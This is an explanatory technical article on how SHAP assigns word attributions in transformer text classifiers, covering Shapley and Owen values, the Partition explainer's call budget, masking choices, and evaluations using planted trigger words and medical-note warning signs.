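# SHAP Explanations of Transformer Text Classifiers: When They Point to Cue Words and When They Spread Credit Thinly

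## How SHAP gives each word of a text a score

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. Applied to a text classifier, it gives each word a number, called its attribution, which is positive if the word raised the model's score for a label and negative if the word lowered it. The explanation is post hoc, meaning that an analyst computes it after training, without changing the model. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, describe SHAP and an older method, LIME, as the two most widely adopted techniques of this kind.

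Most people see SHAP scores in a colour map of the text, with red behind words that push towards the label, blue behind words that push away from it, and darker shades for larger scores. In *ferret*, a software library for comparing explanation methods, Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) ran SHAP on a sentiment classifier that gave "Great movie for a great nap!" a 92% probability of being positive. Each "great" received 0.35, "movie" received 0.12, and no other token got more than 0.06, so the darkest red would mark the two uses of "great" as the main contributors to the positive label.

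*Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a tutorial in SHAP's documentation, includes a sentence from a review of a science-fiction series that complains of silly prosthetics, cheap cardboard sets, stilted dialogues and one-dimensional characters. The sentence is clearly negative, but no single word makes it so. SHAP split it into a dozen pieces, all shaded pale blue, with scores between −0.19 and −0.66. The word "and" (−0.54) scored almost as low as "cheap cardboard sets" (−0.61).

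The map of the "great nap" sentence shows concentrated attribution, in which a few words hold most of the total absolute score. The map of the cardboard sets shows diffuse attribution, in which the score is spread over many words in small amounts. A diffuse map may mean that the model draws on many weak signals, or that the procedure stopped before it got down to single words. Readers can't tell which from the colours, so they need to know how the scores are computed.

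### The classifier

RoBERTa is a language model that researchers at Facebook AI released in 2019 as a better-trained version of Google's BERT. A classifier built on it first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "movie" is usually one token, and rarer words break into several. Each token becomes a list of numbers, 768 of them in the base version of RoBERTa, and twelve layers of computation then rework these lists. In every layer a mechanism by the name of attention mixes information between positions, so that the numbers at "good" come to depend on whether "not" stands in front of it. (Attention weights look like ready-made word scores, but they do not add up to the prediction, for reasons that belong with film reviews.)

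Every text begins with a special start token that has no meaning of its own. After the last layer, a small output layer uses the numbers at this position to compute one raw score per label, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. With two labels, the difference between the raw scores equals the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). Log-odds are often the better scale for explanations because probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly change even when the evidence changes a lot.

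RoBERTa learned its general command of language by predicting hidden words in a large body of unlabelled text. Developers turn it into a classifier by fine-tuning, which means adding a new output layer and training the whole network further on labelled examples, such as reviews marked positive or negative. The "great nap" classifier is a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, the multilingual version. The model in SHAP's tutorial is DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and it works in much the same way.

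The classifier makes its prediction from the numbers at one position, which depend on the entire text. It doesn't produce a score for each word, so any method that divides the credit among words has to construct those scores afterwards.

### Shapley values

SHAP's rule for dividing credit comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a group should divide a payoff they had earned together when some had contributed more than others. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied his answer to machine learning, treating the input features as the members of the group and the model's output as the payoff. Researchers began applying SHAP to BERT classifiers around 2021.

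For a text, the players are the tokens. Let N be the set of all n tokens, and let v(S) be the model's output when only the tokens in S remain visible and a placeholder covers the rest. The Shapley value of token i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of adding tokens in which exactly the tokens in S come before token i. The second is the change in the output when i is added to the tokens in S. The Shapley value is therefore the token's average effect on the output over every order in which the tokens could be added.

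To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the log-odds of "negative" for the text "terrible film" are 0.2 with both words masked, 3.0 with only "terrible" visible, 0.4 with only "film" visible, and 3.6 with both visible.

| Order of joining | "terrible" adds | "film" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "terrible", then "film" | 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.8 | 3.6 − 3.0 = 0.6 |
| "film", then "terrible" | 3.6 − 0.4 = 3.2 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
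| Average (Shapley value) | 3.0 | 0.4 |

The two values sum to 3.4, the difference between the scores for the full text (3.6) and the fully masked text (0.2). Alone, the words add 2.8 and 0.2, or 3.0 in total, but together they add 3.4 because they interact. Shapley's rule splits the extra 0.4 equally, so each word's score includes 0.2 from the interaction, which the finished map doesn't show separately.

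A simpler method, leave-one-out, scores a word by how much the prediction changes when only that word is removed. Here it would give "terrible" 3.2 and "film" 0.6. These scores sum to 3.8, which exceeds the total to be shared because leave-one-out counts the surplus twice.

*Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) lists the four properties that make Shapley values appealing. Efficiency means that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Symmetry means that two tokens with the same effect in every combination get equal scores. The null player property means that a token that never changes the output gets a score of zero. Additivity means that if a model adds the outputs of two others, each token's score is the sum of its scores for those two models. Shapley proved that no other scoring rule has all four properties.

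The proof guarantees less than people sometimes assume. Efficiency fixes only the total of the scores, so a map can satisfy it exactly and still mislead readers about single words. Symmetry can itself spread credit thinly. If any one of five words is enough to trigger the label, each gets a fifth of the credit. Experiments with planted triggers, some redundant and some that work only together, show how much this matters.

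### What stands in for a missing word

The formula requires the model's output for texts with some words missing, but a classifier accepts only complete texts, so SHAP fills the gaps. According to the documentation for SHAP's text masker, the default filler is the tokenizer's mask token, which stood for hidden words during BERT-style pretraining. If the tokenizer has no mask token, SHAP inserts three dots. An option replaces a run of masked tokens with a single placeholder.

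The choice of filler can change the result a great deal. In SHAP's sentiment tutorial, the log-odds of "positive" for "I like this movie." are 5.16. Replacing "like" and "this" with mask tokens lowers them to 0.60, but replacing the same two words with three dots lowers them only to 4.22. The measured effect of removing the pair is therefore 4.56 with mask tokens and 0.94 with dots. Neither figure is the true effect of leaving the words out, since both depend on how the classifier handles text of a kind that was probably rare or absent in its fine-tuning data.

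The baseline also varies from text to text. It is the output for the fully masked text, a string of placeholders as long as the original. For the two film reviews in the tutorial, the baselines are 0.437 and 0.461 on the probability scale, so the output with every word masked is not quite an even chance.

Some papers describe the baseline differently. Ghosh, for instance, writes that the explainer sets its baseline using a background dataset, a subset of the test sentences. SHAP usually works this way on tables of numbers, but according to its documentation, the text masker returns one masked copy of the text for each mask and does no averaging.

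### The Partition explainer

An exact calculation requires the model's output for every subset of tokens. Ten tokens have 1,024 subsets, twenty have more than a million, and a paragraph has far too many to evaluate. SHAP's default procedure for text, the Partition explainer, reduces the work by scoring groups of neighbouring tokens first and then splitting the groups.

PartitionExplainer first builds a tree. Neighbouring tokens merge into pairs, pairs into phrases, and phrases into clauses, until one group covers the text. The tree depends only on the text, so the classifier doesn't affect which tokens are grouped together. *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, a set of Chinese-language notes on debugging the library, traces the procedure for the sentence "What a great movie! if you have no taste." In its tree, "great" joins "movie", and "what a" joins "great movie". Near the top,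 one branch holds the exclamation up to its punctuation mark, and the other holds the clause that begins with "if".

The explainer then works downwards, treating the two halves of each group as players in a small game. For the exclamation and the "if" clause, the values can be calculated from the model outputs in the notes. Converted to log-odds of "positive", these outputs are −0.69 with everything masked, 8.45 for the exclamation alone, −3.03 for the "if" clause alone, and 8.78 for the full sentence. The exclamation adds 9.14 when unmasked first and 11.81 when unmasked second, an average of 10.47. The "if" clause subtracts 2.34 when unmasked first but adds 0.33 when unmasked second, because this classifier does not detect the joke and rates the full sentence as slightly more likely to be positive than the exclamation alone. The average for the "if" clause is −1.00.

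The same calculation repeats inside each half, and inside each half of a half. The resulting scores are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. A Shapley value averages over every order of joining, whereas an Owen value averages only over orders that keep each group together. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write the rule out for trees that split in two. Their work is on images, but the recursion is the same. With Q for the tokens already visible and T for the group under examination, token i receives

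Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁), if T splits into T₁ (which contains i) and T₂

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = [ v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q) ] / |T|, if T stays whole

The first line averages over two cases, one with the sibling group visible and one with it masked. The second line matters more for reading a map, because it divides a group's credit equally among its tokens when the group is not split.

Some groups of tokens stay whole because the explainer can call the model only a limited number of times. The default limit in SHAP's *_partition.py*, the source file for the procedure, is 500 calls for each text. The explainer uses two calls for the fully masked text and the full text, then two more for each split. When it runs out of calls, it passes the credit of each unsplit group down the tree in proportion to the size of the branches, so every token in the group gets an equal share.

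Five hundred calls are enough to split only a short text completely. Each group is visited once for every combination of contexts above it, so the number of visits per group doubles with each level down the tree. A perfectly balanced tree over 16 tokens takes 170 calls to split completely, and one over 32 tokens takes 682. Real trees are less even and take more calls. The sentence about the great movie has 13 tokens, including the special ones at either end, and splitting its tree completely would take 494 calls.

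In the release traced in the debugging notes, this stage received only 248 calls, and some groups of words were never split. "Great" and "movie" each score 3.89 because they stayed together as a pair. "If", "you", "have", "no", "taste" and the full stop each score −0.17, which is the clause's −1.00 divided by six. These equal scores don't show that the classifier treats "movie" as equally positive to "great", or "no" like a full stop.

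So a map can look diffuse for a purely technical reason, and the effect grows with the length of the text. RoBERTa takes up to 512 tokens. If the explainer split a text of that length evenly, it would use 170 model calls to reach sixteen groups of 32 tokens, and it would hit the limit of 500 before it had halved all of those groups. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) applies the Partition explainer at its default setting to a fine-tuned RoBERTa that predicts the outcome of court cases. The paper describes the 500 as background samples, but the source code shows that it is a cap on model calls. For texts as long as judgments, that cap determines how fine the explanation can be.

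The explainer splits groups of tokens unevenly. It keeps the waiting groups in a queue and next splits the one whose presence changes the output most, after weighting for depth. If the text has a strong cue word, this isolates it quickly. In the science-fiction review, SHAP isolated one "good" as a single token with a score of 0.268 on the probability scale, but left the nine tokens of "am willing to put up with a lot." as one group with a total score of 0.016. If the text has no cue word, the calls are spread across many groups, and many of those groups stay whole. The limit on calls therefore exaggerates the contrast between concentrated and diffuse maps, even where the contrast is real. It can also hide strong words. If "brilliant" and "tedious" fall in one group and cancel out, the group looks unimportant and may still be unsplit when the calls run out.

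According to the tutorial *Partition explainer*, SHAP's partition method often leaves credit on groups of features, which is reasonable for text and images because it makes sense there to give credit to a contiguous chunk. A phrase such as "cheap cardboard sets" arguably conveys its meaning as a whole. According to SHAP's class documentation, a group of closely related features also receives the credit it would have had as a single feature, regardless of what happens when masking breaks the group up. Users can avoid leaving credit on groups by raising the limit on model calls. With unlimited calls, according to the tutorial, the Partition explainer gives the same answer as the library's exact method. Few papers report the limit they used, so their readers cannot tell whether thinly spread credit reflects the model or an unfinished calculation.

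### From tokens to words

People want scores for words, so most studies add up the scores of a word's tokens. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), which compares its filter against unsafe prompts with SHAP, sums over all tokens whose characters overlap with the word. Ghosh also sums the token scores, because this preserves their total and the word scores therefore still account for the whole prediction. Averaging the token scores would not preserve the total.

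Within an unsplit group, summing token scores gives a word more credit just for having more tokens, because the group's score is shared equally among its tokens. A word that the tokenizer breaks into three pieces gets three times the credit of a one-piece neighbour. In the science-fiction review, "underfunded" and the comma after it form an unsplit group of four tokens, so the word gets three quarters of the group's score and the comma one quarter.

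This problem is more likely in languages that a tokenizer splits into smaller pieces. *An Explainable System for Offensive Content Detection in Nastaliq Urdu* (2026) examines SHAP maps for four Urdu comments and finds that in three of them, much of the credit falls on function words and topical vocabulary rather than on what makes the comment offensive. According to the paper, the method may be partly responsible, possibly because of how Urdu subwords are aggregated, but testing this is left to future work. Urdu and other right-to-left scripts can also be displayed incorrectly. Zia and Malik found that SHAP's and LIME's default plots garbled the feature labels, with character error rates between 0.82 and 0.98, although the underlying scores were correct.

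### Measuring concentration

How concentrated a map is can be put into one number. Let pᵢ be the absolute score of word i divided by the sum of all absolute scores in the text. The effective number of words is

1 / Σ pᵢ²

Economists use the same sum of squared shares to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. If one word holds 0.9 of the total and nine others share the remaining 0.1, dividing 1 by this sum gives about 1.2. If forty words have equal shares, it gives 40.

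Most studies judge by eye how concentrated the scores are. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of harmful-content detection, calls SHAP's attributions sparse and gives one example, a toxic comment in which a minority of tokens drove the prediction. Ghosh calculates the mean absolute score per text, but that measures the size of the scores, not how they are spread across the words. A text with one word at 0.4 and nine at zero has the same mean as a text with ten words at 0.04.

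*ferret* reports scores for "Great movie for a great nap!" that give an effective number of 3.6 out of seven tokens, which fits the impression of two strong words and some weaker ones. For the sentence about having no taste, the effective number is 3.9. That figure would have been about 2.1 if the explainer had split "great movie" and given all the credit to "great", so leaving one pair of words unsplit can nearly double the measure.

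The choice of scale matters even more. SHAP prints the map of the science-fiction review in both probabilities and log-odds, using the same model, text and budget. The review has about 130 tokens and is scathing, but the classifier gives the tutorial's shortened version a 92% chance of being positive. On the probability scale, the "good" near the end holds 19% of the total absolute score, and the effective number of tokens is about 20. On the log-odds scale, its share drops to 8% and the effective number rises to about 52. Comparing effective numbers is informative only between maps with the same scale, filler and budget, and preferably between texts of similar length.

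The sum of absolute scores also counts words that push the prediction in opposite directions. In the probability map of this review, the prediction rises from a baseline of 0.44 to 0.92, a net change of 0.48, but the absolute scores sum to about 1.4. Much of what looks like thinly spread credit comes from praise and criticism whose scores partly cancel, and a reader who sees only the strongest red words misses this.

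### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model relied on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, and researchers usually measure it by comparing the highlighted words with those that human annotators marked as the reasons for a label. In "Great movie for a great nap!", most people would point to "nap", which SHAP scored at zero. SHAP's scores explain the sentence poorly but seem to explain the classifier well. Attanasio and colleagues draw a useful diagnosis from them, which is that the word "great" pushes this model towards "positive" regardless of context.

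The researchers checked faithfulness by removing words. If the highlighted tokens matter, deleting them should lower the predicted probability (comprehensiveness), and keeping only them should preserve it (sufficiency, where a small drop is good). With SHAP's ranking, deleting the top tokens lowered the probability by 0.41 on average, and keeping only those tokens lowered it by 0.09. The corresponding drops were 0.01 and 0.53 for LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions on randomly masked copies of the text, and 0.05 and 0.50 for Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. A variant of Integrated Gradients agreed more closely with leave-one-out scores than SHAP did (0.52 to 0.43), although deleting its top-ranked tokens did not change the prediction.

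That result came from one sentence, but on ten hateful posts with human annotations, Attanasio and colleagues again found SHAP the most faithful method overall, while the plain gradient of the model's output gave the most plausible explanations. Ten posts are too few to establish a ranking, but the difference shows why agreement with human annotators is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model.

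Deletion tests have a weakness when evaluating SHAP, because both the tests and SHAP measure how the model's output changes when tokens are hidden or removed. If the model reacts oddly to texts with missing words, the SHAP scores and the test results will share the error. Researchers can test SHAP without relying on deletion by planting a word that decides the label and checking whether SHAP gives it a high score.

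## Planted trigger words: tests where the right answer is known

When a researcher plants the words that decide a label, the correct scores depend on the rule that connects those words to the label. If the rule is simple, the researcher can calculate the scores in a few lines of arithmetic, without a language model.

### Rules with one or two triggers

Suppose a filter outputs 1 if a text contains the code word "velvet" and 0 if it doesn't. Unmasking "velvet" raises the output from 0 to 1 no matter which other words are visible. Its Shapley value is therefore 1 and every other word's is 0, which makes the effective number of words 1.

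If the filter reacts to either "velvet" or "cobalt" and the text contains both, the word that joins first raises the output to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. If the filter instead requires both words, only the second to join raises the output to 1. Each word comes second in half of the orders, so each again gets 1/2.

The either/or rule and the rule that requires both words therefore produce the same SHAP scores. Someone trying to get a text past the filter would have to delete both words under the first rule but only one under the second, and the scores don't show which rule the model uses.

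Leave-one-out does separate the two rules. Under the either/or rule, removing one word doesn't change the output because the other word is still there, so both words score 0 and the map shows no cue. When the filter requires both words, removing either one takes the output from 1 to 0, so each word scores 1. The scores then add up to 2, although the output was only 1.

What the Shapley values leave out fits into one number, the pairwise interaction. For words i and j, with the words in S already visible, it is

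v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

This is the effect of adding both words minus the sum of their separate effects. It equals 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the either/or rule and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the rule that requires both. In the "terrible film" example, it is 3.6 − 3.0 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4.

| Rule | Shapley values | Leave-one-out | Pairwise interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 1 | 1 | none |
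| Either of two triggers | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 0 | −1 |
| Both triggers required | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1 | +1 |

In a longer text the number can change with the set S, so Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens defined the Shapley interaction index, which averages it over all possible sets. *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that this index does not satisfy the efficiency property. In the table, the two word scores and the interaction sum to 0 for the either/or rule and to 2 for the other rule, although the filter's output is 1 in both cases. The index is best read alongside the word scores, as a separate measure of how two words combine.

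The interaction index can also be zero when words do interact. Suppose a rule fires when at least two of three words are present. For any pair, the interaction is +1 when the third word is masked and −1 when it is visible, so the average is zero. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) generalizes this to a majority rule over any number of features, where the index is zero for every pair. An interaction of zero is therefore weak evidence that words act independently, especially when the label depends on whether enough signals are present.

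### More than one correct answer

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) works through rules with graded outputs, including one that returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For "The movie was good, it was actually nice." the rule returns 0.7, and only "nice" is needed to produce that output. The exact Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". The word "good" gets credit because it would raise the output from 0 to 0.6 if "nice" were missing.

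The same paper compares these values with the minimal sufficient subset, a group of words that produces the same output by itself but would not if any of them were removed. In the example, that subset is "nice" alone. For "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good.", it is "very" and "good", whereas the Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". "Nice" scores about three times as high as "very", although deleting "nice" would leave the output at 0.9.

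Camburu and colleagues treat both explanations as correct. The subset shows what was enough for this prediction, and the Shapley values show how much each word contributes on average when others are missing. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue more generally that when two attribution methods disagree, asking which is right usually amounts to asking which formal properties one prefers. That is fair for the either/or rule, where 0 and 1/2 are both correct answers, but not every odd score can be justified this way.

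Masking can distort even exact Shapley values. In another example from Camburu and colleagues, a rule rates only the smell of a beer and links each opinion word to the nearest aspect mentioned in the review. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell." it returns −0.3 because of "peculiar". The Shapley values are −0.29 for "smell", +0.26 for "Tastes", −0.14 for "horrible" and −0.13 for "peculiar". "Tastes" gets twice the weight of the word that set the rating, because masking "Tastes" makes the rule attach "horrible" to the smell. If the review calls the taste "amazing" instead, the output is still −0.3, but the value for "Tastes" drops to 0.02 and the value for "peculiar" moves to −0.27.

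### Forty weak words

Suppose a classifier starts from log-odds of 0 (a probability of 0.5), and each of forty words in a text adds 0.1 to the log-odds. The log-odds reach 4, which is a probability of 0.98. Each word adds 0.1 whatever order the words are added in, so SHAP on the log-odds scale gives each word 0.1, or 2.5% of the credit, and the effective number of words is 40. The SHAP map is pale throughout even though the classifier is almost certain.

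This map is entirely faithful, since there is no cue word to find. Naive Bayes, an old and simple classifier, works much like this, adding up the log-odds that each feature contributes. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) proves that, for two labels and a suitable baseline, the Shapley values of naive Bayes differ from those contributions only by a shift that is the same for every input.

Forty strong words can split the credit as thinly as forty weak ones. If any one of forty triggers is enough to fire a rule, each gets 1/40 of the credit. Leave-one-out hardly helps to distinguish the two cases, because deleting one word changes the output by 0 for the triggers and by less than 0.002 for the weak words. Running the model on one word at a time does distinguish them, since a single trigger gives an output of 1 and a single weak word gives a probability of 0.52.

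### Saturation and the choice of scale

Deleting one of forty weak words has a tiny effect because of saturation, the flattening of probabilities near 0 and 1. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) illustrates this using a medical note with two redundant warning signs. Removing one lowers the log-odds by more than a third, from 4.5 to 2.8, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

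This affects SHAP less than leave-one-out, because SHAP also tests each word in contexts where most of the others are hidden and the probability still has room to change. In the forty-word example, leave-one-out on the probability scale gives each word a credit of about 0.002, while SHAP gives each word 0.012. Computing SHAP on log-odds removes the squeeze altogether. The analyst converts each output to log-odds before dividing the credit, which requires no further calls to the model. Delaunay calls his version S1-SHAP and acknowledges that the option dates from the original SHAP paper. He also clips probabilities at 0.0001 and 0.9999 to keep the logarithm finite.

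According to SHAP's reference page for text pipelines, the conversion to log-odds is off by default, so analysts get probabilities unless they turn it on. Shapley values sum to the right total on either scale, but the conversion changes how much a piece of evidence counts when the model is already nearly certain. SHAP's sentiment tutorial recommends the conversion for a slightly inaccurate reason, which is that probabilities are not additive and converting them makes the scores sum correctly to the output.

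Whether two warning signs interact also depends on the scale. Suppose that removing the second sign from Delaunay's note as well lowers the log-odds by another 1.7, to 1.1. On the log-odds scale, the two effects add up, so the interaction is 0. In probabilities, the interaction is 0.989 − 0.943 − 0.943 + 0.750, or about −0.15, so the signs look partly redundant.

### Shortcuts that BERT learned in training

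In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) described a way to plant rules in classifiers through their training data, before anyone had run such tests on SHAP at scale. They inserted made-up tokens into copies of some film reviews and Wikipedia comments, and labelled each copy according to its tokens. The copies made each dataset 20% larger. The team fine-tuned BERT on the combined data and also trained an LSTM, an older type of network.

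The team planted three kinds of shortcut. In the first, a single token determined the label. In the second, that token determined the label only if another special token was also present. In the third, two tokens appeared together and their order determined the label. They also inserted single special tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, to stop the model from treating every special token as a shortcut.

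A check confirmed that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test texts where only the planted tokens predicted the label, the BERT models scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The right answer was therefore known with more certainty than human highlighting can provide.

The researchers measured precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut. On BERT, LIME scored 0.98 to 1.00 on single-token shortcuts with its best settings, but only 0.59 to 0.88 on two-token shortcuts. Integrated Gradients did worse, scoring 0.47 to 0.71 on two-token shortcuts even in its best configuration. The most precise method was the size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes as a token's numbers change. It scored 0.99 or more in seven of nine tests, but it has no sign, so it can't show which label a token favours. On the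 LSTM, it scored only about 0.5 on two-token shortcuts.

Bastings and colleagues tested LIME but not SHAP. One of their results is still relevant to SHAP because both methods hide words. On short film reviews with a two-token shortcut, LIME's precision was 0.88 when the filler was the token for unknown words and 0.62 when it was the mask token, which is SHAP's default. They suspect that the mask token did worse because it never appears during fine-tuning.

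### The same test on SHAP

Delaunay's audit includes the test of SHAP that was missing, but on models quite unlike RoBERTa. It covers five "System 1" decision models, a type that the company TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026 with a model named Jev. These models take a text and a question and return probabilities for a fixed list of answers, without generating text. The five have 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, compared with roughly 0.1 billion for the base version of RoBERTa, and they are decoders, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it.

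He also planted the rules differently, by putting them in the question instead of having the models learn them from training data. One rule, for example, was to classify a patient's note as "immediate" if it mentioned the code word "velvet", whatever the symptoms. The notes described routine cases, which the models otherwise gave a probability below 0.02 of being immediate. The explainer hid words in the note but not in the question.

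There were 86 cases of six types. Sixteen had a single trigger, and eight had one in upper case. Sixteen used an either/or rule with two triggers, twelve fired on any of three, and sixteen required both of two. The last eighteen combined a real trigger with a decoy, such as "velvety" next to "velvet". The paper's appendix gives slightly different counts for the upper-case and decoy types. Delaunay tested each model on every case twice, once with three possible answers and once as a yes/no question.

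An explanation can recover a rule only if the model follows it. The smallest model followed 33.7% of the rules, while the other four followed between 88.4% and 96.5%. The smallest model followed the either/or rules in yes/no form but failed on those that required two words. Delaunay computed explanations only where a model had followed the rule, and left out the largest model at this stage.

For SHAP he used KernelSHAP, which hides random subsets of words and estimates Shapley values from the results with a weighted regression. It scores every word separately, so it has none of the Partition explainer's unsplit groups. With up to 512 subsets per text, the methods achieved the following precision, where 1.00 means a method ranked the triggers above all other words every time.

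| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | SHAP on probabilities | SHAP on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trigger | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Upper-case trigger | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Either of two | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Any of three | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both of two | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Trigger with decoy | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of this follows from how the made-up rules work. Leave-one-out does well when removing one word switches the rule off and badly when another trigger keeps it on. It still partly works on the either/or rule because a real model's probability drops slightly when one trigger is removed. The probability stayed somewhere between 0.97 and 0.999, but these small drops were often enough to rank the triggers above the other words.

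SHAP found the triggers under every rule and on both scales, and its maps were strongly concentrated. A single trigger held 87% of the positive credit on the probability scale and 83% on the log-odds scale, compared with a calculated ideal of 100%. The rest fell on ordinary words in the note. A little credit on other words is normal even when one word determines the label.

### Telling "either" from "both"

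A ranking that puts the triggers first doesn't show how they combine, so Delaunay took the highest-scoring words, at most six, ran the model on every combination of them, and computed the Shapley interaction index for each pair. He counted a rule as recovered if the trigger pairs ranked highest and had the right sign, negative for redundant words and positive for words that take effect only together.

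When calculated on probabilities, the index recovered 23 of 28 either/or rules with two triggers (82.1%) and 16 of 28 with three (57.1%). On log-odds, it recovered all 28 rules with two triggers and 25 of 28 with three (89.3%). Using log-odds made a large difference here, although it had made almost none to the ranking of single words. Delaunay attributes this to saturated probabilities, which flatten the differences used to calculate the interaction.

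For rules that required both words, the result was reversed: recovery was 100% on probabilities and 92% on log-odds. When either trigger is missing, the predicted probability for these notes is near zero, where log-odds magnify trivial changes. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, about as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.91. Neither scale is always better, and an analyst can compute both because the conversion takes almost no computation.

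Averaging over contexts was essential. Delaunay also tried a shortcut that measures the interaction only once, with all the other words visible. For the rule with three triggers, it recovered 1 case in 28 on either scale. The third trigger keeps the output at 1 whether or not the other two are visible, so their measured interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0.

These percentages come from few cases. Delaunay describes the 28 evaluations as all those in which a model followed the rule, but the compliance rates he reports imply more than twice as many for the two-trigger rule. The planted code words are also unusually easy to detect because they are unrelated to the rest of the note. In real sentences, where "not" and "good" interact through grammar, other methods become relevant, as film reviews show.

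The whole procedure is practical for small models. A SHAP explanation with 512 subsets took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the fast decision models, which answer a single query in 24 to 64 milliseconds. Computing the interactions takes at most 64 more calls. A general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters took about 15 seconds when Delaunay read the probabilities off the first output token, and 4 to 41 minutes when the model had to write out its answers.

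Even 512 subsets leave some noise in the SHAP rankings. On ten texts, Delaunay compared them with rankings from 1,024 subsets and found rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.86. A strong trigger will stay at the top, but words with nearly equal scores may change order from one run to the next, so their ranking means little in a diffuse map.

### Warning signs in medical notes

The audit's emergency-room notes are closer to ordinary text. A program assembled each note from a few sentences. One or two contained the medical warning signs, or flags, that determined how urgent the case was, and the others gave neutral details. A third of the notes also had a sentence that was alarming but medically irrelevant, such as one about a worried family asking for help. Delaunay checked how many of the top-ranked words came from the flag sentences.

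Leave-one-out did best this time. On notes that the smallest model had classified correctly, 55 to 56% of leave-one-out's top words lay in the flag sentences, compared with 50 to 52% for LIME, 48 to 49% for both versions of SHAP and about 33% for a random ranking. Leave-one-out also agreed best with human highlighting on a separate task about pairs of sentences. According to Delaunay, it did best on the notes because most contain only one or two flags, so deleting a key medical phrase has a direct effect, whereas Shapley methods spread credit over all the words that occur together.

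Another possible reason is that the model did not always rely on the flags, even though they determine the correct label. It classified only 64% of the notes correctly. One note began by saying that a woman "presents to the emergency department" and went on to describe a continuous seizure and dangerously low blood pressure. SHAP on probabilities gave 0.27 to "seizing" and 0.22 to "emergency", a word from the neutral opening. If the model does react to "emergency", the test lowers SHAP's score for a correct attribution.

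Deletion tests on the same model support this reading. Delaunay removed words from the notes in the order of their scores and averaged the probability that remained in the yes/no version. Lower is better, and he got 0.33 with leave-one-out, 0.21 with SHAP on probabilities and 0.18 with SHAP on log-odds. Like SHAP, these tests depend on texts with missing words, so they are not conclusive. But they suggest that SHAP was better at finding the words that affected the model's output, even though leave-one-out was better at finding the words that should matter.

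A test on malicious prompts ranked the methods in a similar order. In attacks that one of the larger models had detected, typical command words such as "ignore" and "system" made up 33% of the top-ranked words under leave-one-out, 23% under SHAP on log-odds, and only 9% under SHAP on probabilities. Because the model was almost certain about these attacks, the choice between log-odds and probabilities mattered even for single words.

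### Texts with nothing to find

Planted triggers show whether a method finds a cue that exists. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, examined what happens when there is no cue. They fine-tuned BERT and its modern successor ModernBERT on meaningless strings of 20 tokens with randomly assigned labels. One dataset contained only commas and full stops. Because the classifiers could only guess, the highest-scoring token should fall equally often on every position over many texts.

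None of the six methods tested spread credit evenly across positions in the text. The methods were the Partition version of SHAP, LIME, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, and variants of the last two that multiply by the input. The researchers scored the deviation from an even spread from 0 to 1. On ModernBERT and the comma dataset, the plain gradient deviated most, at 0.66, and strongly favoured the start of the text. SHAP scored 0.26, Integrated Gradients 0.16 and LIME 0.07. Preferences for one symbol over the other were weaker in this dataset, at 0.05 for SHAP and 0.10 for Integrated Gradients, which favoured full stops.

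Part of this may come from the classifiers, since a model that has learned nothing can still react more to some positions than to others. But the methods gave different results for the same models, so at least some of them must add a positional bias. For SHAP, the unsplit groups are a plausible cause. Picking one top scorer from such a group means breaking a tie, perhaps always in favour of the same end. Kamp and colleagues did not investigate this.

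The usual deletion tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, did not detect the bias. Their scores were near zero for nearly all methods, including the heavily biased plain gradient, because removing tokens hardly affects a classifier that is guessing. So even when a model has no real evidence, its attribution map still gives some word the highest score, and the choice of that word can follow a systematic pattern that the standard tests don't detect.

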